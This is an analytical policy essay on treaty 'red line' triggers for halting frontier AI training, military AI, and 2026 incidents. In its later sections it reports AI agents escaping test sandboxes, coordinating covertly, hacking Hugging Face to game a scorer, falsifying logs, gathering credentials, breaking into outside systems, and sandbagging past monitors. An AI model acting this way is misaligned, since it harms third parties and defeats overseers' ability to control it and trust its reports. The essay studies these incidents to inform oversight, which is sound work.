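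Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time, for tasks including assessing intelligence, planning strikes and working through battlefield scenarios. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. If the officials' account is right, having a person approve each target offers little protection when that person relies on the same outdated information as the machine.

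In the mutual-fear formula, a disaster like this counts towards h, the harm from accidents. The disaster had no visible effect on American policy. On 5 June, three months into the war, Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders agencies to give national security staff wide access to the best frontier models "without delay". The memorandum justifies the hurry partly by claiming that America's competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight.

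### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The memorandum followed a dispute over who may limit the military's use of AI. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy under which suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. It said the weapons restriction would last only until its models could be trusted not to fire on civilians or friendly soldiers.

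On 27 February, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred it from business with military contractors. Hours later, American forces were using Claude in Iran, according to Wall Street Journal and Axios reports summarised in Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The Pentagon had given itself six months to remove the company's models. It signed a deal with OpenAI to replace them, also on 27 February.

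Under its deal, OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud. Its national security chief argued that this keeps them out of weapons, because an autonomous weapon has to run its model on board. This is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but the directing software that CSIS describes could run in a data centre and send its decisions to drones that carry no frontier model.

NSPM-11 then turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or block an AI system that American forces depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

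The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is good evidence that Washington values the freedom to build fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had long been the only AI company cleared for classified defence networks, and the Pentagon was willing to lose it over a restriction on weapons that no country had fully fielded. But officials were objecting to a limit that a private supplier imposed on the United States alone, and they might view a limit that also bound China differently.

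### What the Chinese military is asking for

China publishes no comparable budget, so outsiders rely on its military's procurement requests and its officers' writings. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology analysed thousands of requests issued by the People's Liberation Army (PLA) since 2022, which are better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what works. Hiebert reports that they found requests for prototype AI to pilot unmanned combat vehicles, track ships, respond to cyberattacks, and identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space.

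The goal in Chinese doctrine is "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI is expected to speed up every step between noticing a target and hitting it, so the side that decides faster will win. The PLA has a particular reason to want help with decisions because it has not fought a major war since 1979. Its own newspapers complain of the "five incapables", officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises.

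The Georgetown researchers also suggest a political motive. More than half of the PLA's top officers have lost their posts in purges since 2022, according to Hiebert, and AI could make the leadership less dependent on commanders it distrusts. A party that doubts its generals' loyalty would probably like software that checks their judgement, but it might be even more nervous about software that can open fire without human approval.

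Some of these systems already use large language models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle running on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that a DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners, but nobody outside China can check how good those assessments were.

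China also displays its machines to impress people. State television has shown real armed robot dogs in combat drills and a computer rendering of a mothership that would launch drones from orbit. Swarms of cheap, ordinary drones are less spectacular but would be more useful in an attack on Taiwan, because the defenders might run out of missiles before the PLA ran out of drones.

### The rules each government has set for itself

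The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), first issued in 2012, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon has never clearly defined "appropriate". Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. When the Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

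NSPM-11 required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September 2026, and to review it every year after that. Congressional Democrats feared the administration wanted to weaken the safeguards, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. CSIS wanted the update to extend the rules to directing software. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also favoured updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

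A Senate committee tried to put firmer rules into law. Liang reports that its draft defence bill would require a way for operators to step in or shut a weapon down, and records of how it chose its targets. The bill would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. But the same draft endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version is less specific.

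The Pentagon has given fewer resources to oversight than to drones. Congress's auditors found that its office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The Pentagon also proposed cutting the budget of its independent weapons-testing office by two-thirds.

China's position sounds stricter. In 2018, it told the UN talks that it favoured banning fully autonomous lethal weapons, then explained that it meant banning their use, not their development. In a 2022 working paper, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and "unacceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

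1. It is lethal.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any stage of its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets.
5. It learns by itself and can develop beyond what people expected.

If a weapon must meet all five criteria to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing. Commanders have little reason to want a weapon that can't be recalled and attacks indiscriminately, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. A drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch would still be allowed. Such a ban would easily meet the mutual-fear test, because Beijing would be renouncing a weapon that is more dangerous than useful to its owner. China may therefore have promised less than it seemed to when it told the UN Security Council in 2025 that it opposed lethal weapons that operate without human intervention.

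### What they have accepted from others

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which requires consensus, so any one member can block a decision. They still have not agreed on a definition (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In 2025, the United States and China joined Israel and Russia in insisting on keeping the word "lethal", which most countries wanted to drop because it could exempt weapons that injure people or destroy objects (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). The United States also argued that human judgement and control are useful for complying with the law but are not legal requirements.

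At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted the supporters midway through the week in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was cut back on the last night. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, a draft still called for countries to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 they had been cut. The countries agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

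Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States blocked the treaty mandate. The United States had wanted voluntary norms. China may have been glad to let them block it, since the consensus rule lets a country benefit from another country's veto, but this is a guess. According to the same article, a group of experts will work on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether the result should be binding.

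The two governments have also grown less willing to sign voluntary statements. Both endorsed the declaration from the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in The Hague in 2023. Only the United States signed the next one, in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, neither signed, and only 35 of the 85 countries present did. That declaration built on a report by a commission of experts, who wanted military AI to comply with international law and people to remain responsible for it from design to use. Horowitz, by then at the Council on Foreign Relations, warned of a "growing gap" between diplomats' talk of constraints and what armed forces were doing.

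### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

After these refusals, it is a little surprising that Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding on military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on American television the next day (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). According to Bessent, humans should always take part in any military decision that AI makes, and AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

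The first rule covers every decision, even a single drone's choice of a truck as its target, while the second covers only major operations, such as the opening of an air campaign. Bessent then repeated the narrower rule, saying that no major operation should begin without human involvement. He did not define "major" or say what involvement requires.

No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is broader and does not mention weapons. Bessent did not mention a way to check compliance, and it is hard to think of one. An inspector could see that a command centre had a button for human approval, but not whether anyone would use it in a war.

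The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was just as impossible to verify, but it at least concerned a recognisable event, the launch of a nuclear weapon. A war, however, consists of thousands of smaller decisions, which may add up to a major action that nobody decided to take.

The understanding still gives officers in both countries something to cite against a commander who wants to hand too much control to machines. It may also ease the fear, which both governments have reason to share, that a machine could start a war by accident. But it is poor evidence that either government would accept a halt on the capability.

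A requirement for human control limits how an army uses an AI system but lets the army keep improving it, whereas a halt on developing the capability would deny the army the better system. The Pentagon and the PLA could still get most of what they want from AI under a human-control requirement. Software can find the targets, rank them and plan the attack, and a person can approve the plan. The requirement puts an army at a disadvantage only where approval is too slow or jamming makes it impossible. Even then, the army could build a fully autonomous version, keep it in reserve and remove the approval step once war began, which might take only a software update.

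Bessent drew this distinction himself. In the same interview, he said that competition had nothing to do with the agreement, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He evidently saw no conflict between promising human control and training as fast as possible.

### Whether a training halt would reach these weapons

A halt on frontier training would hardly affect the drones. A $2,300 drone has little room for a powerful computer or the battery to run it, so it carries a small model that does one job, such as picking out vehicles in a video. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit lists automatic target recognition and computer vision among the interests of its *Autonomous Warfare* portfolio, and neither requires a frontier model.

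A rough calculation shows how far such models are from the proposed limits. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network from 2015, takes about 8 billion operations to process one picture. Training takes about three times as many per picture, and a typical run goes through 1.28 million pictures 90 times:

8 × 10^9 × 3 × 1.28 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 3 × 10^18 FLOP

That is less than 1/300 of 10^21, the lowest threshold among the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed. A military version could need a hundred times more computation and still fall below that threshold. Even under MIRI's much stricter plan, a group could train ResNet-50 in roughly ten minutes on the 16 advanced chips it would be allowed to keep outside a monitored facility.

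The halt would affect autonomous drones indirectly, probably delaying them slightly without preventing them. Engineers use frontier models to write software, presumably including some that controls drones, and they can use a large model to label pictures or train a smaller one. The next frontier model might make this work faster. But engineers could still do it during a halt with the models they already had, and could keep shrinking those models to fit on chips as the chips improved.

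Planning and targeting are different, because the armed forces increasingly rely on the same general models as everyone else for that work. A better model could process more intelligence, detect more contradictions in it and manage a larger operation without help. It could also make fewer mistakes, and the Pentagon would surely argue that a halt would leave officers with worse tools for avoiding another Minab. That argument has some force if the cause was outdated information that a better model would have flagged, but none if officers had stopped checking.

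If negotiators leave battlefield autonomy off the list of triggers, they lose almost no protection against autonomous drones, because a training halt would not stop those drones. Rules for such weapons have to come from elsewhere, such as the UN talks, and cover what armies build and use. The Beijing scientists' list already omits these weapons, so the omission would matter only for lists like those from the Global Call and the Athens Roundtable.

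If autonomy in planning and targeting were not a trigger, a model could become good enough to run an air campaign by itself without triggering a halt. This is a real loss, but the trigger would be very hard to write. A test of the model cannot show whether a person approves each strike, because that depends on how an army sets up the system. Inspectors could instead measure how well a model runs a simulated war without human help, but both armed forces would have to agree on a realistic simulation, which would reveal how they plan to fight.

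Leaving autonomy off the list of triggers would also do less to win over the Pentagon than it might appear. The Pentagon's drone programmes could continue whether or not autonomy was a trigger, and it would still lose the next model for Maven if another trigger halted training. The PLA would lose the successors to the DeepSeek models in its planning software. Beijing has at least as much reason to object, since it is counting on AI to make up for officers who have never fought a war.

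## What a trimmed list would fail to catch

If negotiators removed every trigger that covers hacking, propaganda or war, four of the five Beijing lines from IDAIS would remain: self-replication and self-improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, and deception of overseers (reworded to cover dangerous abilities in general).

A trigger catches a danger early if it stops training before anyone has a model that can do the damage, and late if it stops training only after the damage has happened. Some dangers would never set off any of the four triggers. The best evidence on timing comes from the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside companies' computers and investigators could date most of the steps in the break-ins.

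### What the agents did in 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires a model to break into software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Each agent, meaning a running copy of a model with tools, was supposed to work alone and offline, but the agents found one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model that was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and never meant for release.

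Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the flags were obtained, so the attack gained them nothing.

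Some agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the board. OpenAI concluded that its agents rarely gave up on hopeless tasks and too readily took on one another's goals, and that its training may have rewarded elaborate cheating. OpenAI had also run the agents without many of the safeguards on its public products.

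Agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) describes these as tests that were easy to notice and adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at the days around the attack. They spent six days at the company and didn't assess its safeguards or the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

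OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. In August, the company found a fourth case, from January. In September, Anthropic said that all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which told the model it had no internet access when it did. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and the model then got into a security company's database.

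Anthropic at first treated these cases mostly as operational failures, in which Claude thought it was in a simulation. In September it retracted much of that. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue, and that they were reckless about possible harm. It found no coordination between agents, no concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task. Its audits before release had given no warning of anything this serious.

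Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In most of those cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

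### Which trigger would have fired, and when

Even a cyber trigger might have fired too late, depending on its threshold. OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. A model is Critical in cyber if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or carry out a novel attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. In August, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, it said for the first time that it could not rule out Critical for a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. A cyber trigger set at High would have fired in February 2026, when OpenAI first gave that rating to a model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

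Of the four triggers on the trimmed list, power seeking comes closest to covering this incident. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's internal services. By mid-July, some had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting passwords and access for the group. One inspector could reasonably call that an undue increase in power, while another could say the agents were cheating on an exam and went too far, which is closer to the motive METR found.

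The power-seeking line covers what a system does, so it can't trigger a halt until someone notices the behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several missed signals. An OpenAI team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, and the people who handled a related outage in early July did not realise what it meant. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) describes another clue from that spring, when OpenAI agents posted roughly 18,000 messages on a defunct German software wiki. OpenAI's security alarm did not go off until 19 July, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

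The deception trigger probably would not have fired. The OpenAI agents' falsifications were minor and meant for the scorer, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything. But when Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat its situation as a simulation. A model can evidently mislead an overseer without trying to, so negotiators would have to decide whether the trigger requires intent.

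Neither company describes an agent copying its own model, and these incidents did not involve weapons of mass destruction. But the weapons trigger could still have stopped training long before July, for a different reason.

### The order in which models reached the thresholds

OpenAI's ratings, up to the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, look like this:

| Area | First rated High | First rated Critical |
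|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | July 2025 | Not reached |
| Cyberattack | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| AI self-improvement | Not reached | Not reached |

Biology was the first area to reach High, the lower of OpenAI's two levels. Fortune (2025) reported in June 2025 that OpenAI expected this soon, and the company gave its ChatGPT agent the rating a month later. High means a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Critical means it could help an expert create a new and highly dangerous one, or do all the engineering without a person.

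OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra passed the High threshold on three of four biology tests. On one, about troubleshooting virus experiments, it scored 56%, compared with about 31% for an expert in the top fifth. It passed none of the four Critical tests. Three of the Critical thresholds are preliminary and rest partly on a survey of 14 experts, so a small change of opinion could move them. In self-improvement, Astra solved 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's research that had taken staff hours or days to fix, which was below the High threshold.

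The cyber rating rests largely on trials against real software. Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser that turned out to lack some of its normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It broke through the defences of an operating system in under 12 hours. But in trials by Irregular, an outside testing company, Astra made no successful attack on fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI rated Astra Critical anyway. A government that had to stop training because of that rating could use Irregular's findings to dispute it.

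Other developers use different scales, but biology was an early concern for them too. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. That year, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 models had reached its early-warning levels for both cyberattack and weapons knowledge, which are set below the danger thresholds. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best models' success rate on tests of skills needed for self-replication rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, although it doubted that the models could replicate themselves in the real world.

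Cyberattack therefore gave the earliest warning only at the higher threshold. If a treaty had used thresholds like OpenAI's High, the trimmed list would have halted training because of biology in July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face attack. With thresholds like Critical, models would clearly have crossed only the one for cyber by September 2026. Astra is very nearly the model that critics of trimming should worry about, because it can attack well-protected systems by itself yet stays below the Critical threshold for weapons and even the High threshold for self-improvement.

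The deception trigger might still have caught Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to underperform deliberately, its monitors did not notice. The Beijing line forbids a system that is "able to" mislead its designers consistently, and Astra arguably qualifies. OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety restrictions unprompted less often than its predecessor, so a line about what a model tends to do would probably not have been triggered. Under the stricter "able to" wording, removing the cyber trigger would not have postponed the halt.

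The self-improvement line has a loophole that may matter more. It exempts improvement that humans approve and assist, and laboratories want AI to speed up their research. According to The Future Society, participants at the Athens Roundtable noted that AI already helps to improve AI, which makes any particular threshold look arbitrary. With a manager's approval, a laboratory could automate most of its research without crossing the line as written.

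A treaty with either a Critical cyber trigger or a High biology trigger would require a halt as soon as it took effect. That may be why governments would refuse either trigger, though this is an inference, since neither government has said so. A list that left out cyber and set high thresholds for everything else would be easier to sign but much less useful, because it would let everyone continue training.

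One compromise would be a new cyber threshold set just above what current models can do, such as solving Irregular's hardest challenges. It would allow the level of skill that got into Hugging Face but give some warning of the next level. Another would be a short halt, which the OpenAI rule allows. In Astra's case, OpenAI paused the internal work that didn't yet comply, added protections and released the model on 3 September. This was the first serious test of a company's cyber trigger, and it delayed some work by weeks at most.

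### The dangers one by one

The judgements below assume that negotiators set the remaining thresholds near OpenAI's Critical level, since lower ones would mean an immediate halt.

| Danger | Trimmed list | If the cyber trigger stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal attacks on infrastructure | Never | Early at High, possibly late at Critical |
| An AI system breaking into outside computers | Late | Early at High, late at Critical |
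| People stealing model weights | Never | Sometimes early |
| A model copying its own weights to outside computers | Early, if inspectors test for the ability | Early |
| Manipulation of officials or the public | Never if people order it, late if a model does it unprompted | No change |
| Military escalation | Never | Almost no change |

None of the four triggers measures whether a model can help a criminal break into a power company. OpenAI's plans cover attacks that spread by themselves through widely used software, shut down industrial equipment or cost the financial system billions of dollars. A criminal could attempt any of these with a model that never sought power or misled its developer. Criminals already try to misuse AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers eight months of operations that the company disrupted, including hacking and fraud. A cyber trigger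 at High would have stopped training well before Astra, but criminals would still have had the models that were already available.

With the trimmed list, inspectors would catch break-ins by an AI system late, because power seeking is the only trigger that clearly applies and they can recognise it only once it has started. By then, the agents may already be inside someone else's network, as happened in July.

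**Theft of weights.** A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. The self-replication trigger should catch a model that can copy itself out, if inspectors test for that ability before the model uses it. It does not cover theft by a foreign spy or a dishonest employee. A cyber trigger would help only against thieves who need a better hacking model than they already have. This gap is serious for a treaty because stealing the other side's best model would be the easiest way to catch up during a halt.

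**Manipulation.** A government that ordered an influence campaign would cross none of the four lines. A model that lobbied an official for more access on its own initiative would count as seeking power, but somebody would have to find out. Participants at the Athens Roundtable thought it would be hard to prove that an AI system had caused a particular psychological harm, because the effects vary and often take time to appear. Still, leaving persuasion out matters less than it seems to, because a training halt would prevent only a small part of the likely gains in persuasiveness.

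No trigger on the trimmed list measures the risk of military escalation. The Athens participants worried that an AI system could misread an enemy's move and set off an automated response before anyone could step in. A cyber trigger would help slightly, because an agent that entered a military network by accident could look like the start of an attack. A better remedy is a rule about who makes the decision, like the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

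### What could replace the cyber trigger

Release controls are the easiest substitute, because Washington already uses them. The Center for American Progress describes a secret, de facto licensing system under which OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The system exempts Chinese open-weight models. Such controls can keep Astra's best hacking skills from most customers. But they would not have prevented any of the summer's known intrusions, since OpenAI's main model was never for sale and Anthropic's four cases all happened in testing. They also leave the government free to use any capabilities it withholds from others.

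Security standards would have done much more to prevent these incidents. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, though it improved them with hindsight. It now encrypts saved versions of Astra, which also helps against theft. Staff who receive the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

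However, the agents in July used flaws nobody knew about to escape from a system that OpenAI had tested. In a newer test using software like that in OpenAI's internal systems, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. A standard that contains one model may therefore fail to contain the next. A secure laboratory also does not protect against a customer or an intelligence agency that has permission to use the model.

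Incident reporting could catch problems that nobody thought to test for. The Future Society argues that reports of real incidents can provide the evidence for setting and adjusting red lines. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. Khalid proposes that the US and China jointly write the rules on what AI companies must detect, log and report.

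A company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January break-in, and a later one had to cover 481 million. Investigation methods are also immature. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) pointed out that the European Union's draft code called for companies to analyse root causes without explaining how. If a report could stop a company's training, the company would have a reason to look less hard for incidents. METR says that, while writing, it worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in.

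Domestic law already covers more dangers than the trimmed list would. OpenAI's governance framework for Californian and European rules covers hacking and manipulation as well as weapons and loss of control. An Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. State attorneys general have opened investigations into OpenAI over Hugging Face. But these laws don't govern what a Chinese lab does in China, and American courts can't give Beijing a reason to stop training when an American company does. Neither government would know how strictly the other was enforcing its own rules.

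Together, these measures could address much of the danger from accidents and criminals, but they would do almost nothing about the risk that the two governments use the same models against each other.

### Testing whether the other triggers fire in time

Whether the four remaining triggers are enough is partly a question that someone could test. For each past incident, the useful figure is

lead time = date of the first serious harm − date on which the trigger would have fired

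and it has to be longer than the time needed to confirm the result, tell the other government and stop training. In the OpenAI case, agents first got unauthorised internet access on 26 May and first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. A trigger that fired on the earlier date would have left 46 days. That is plenty for a company with an off switch, but possibly not for two governments that need to agree on what they are looking at.

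OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model behind the attack, so evaluators could run the four tests on it and any surviving earlier versions. They should also test models that caused no trouble, without knowing which models were which. They would have to set the thresholds beforehand, because almost any behaviour looks like a warning once people know the outcome. If none of the four triggers fired on the versions from May or June, the trimmed list would have missed the clearest case so far.

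A second experiment would test the deception line by having one team train a model to hide a dangerous skill and another try to find it. Astra managed to underperform unnoticed, which suggests that the second team would often fail at present. If it can't find hidden skills, the weapons and self-replication triggers are unreliable too. Rehearsing whole incidents is less informative. When Anthropic recreated the worst of its cases, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%, but the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated.

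Even if the triggers fired in time in all of five independent incidents, their true failure rate could be as high as 45%, the rate at which five successes in a row would happen one time in 20. To show with the same confidence that the triggers miss fewer than one danger in 20, evaluators would need 59 independent cases without a miss. That number is not unrealistic, since METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, but many of those involve similar models making similar mistakes and would count as far fewer independent cases.
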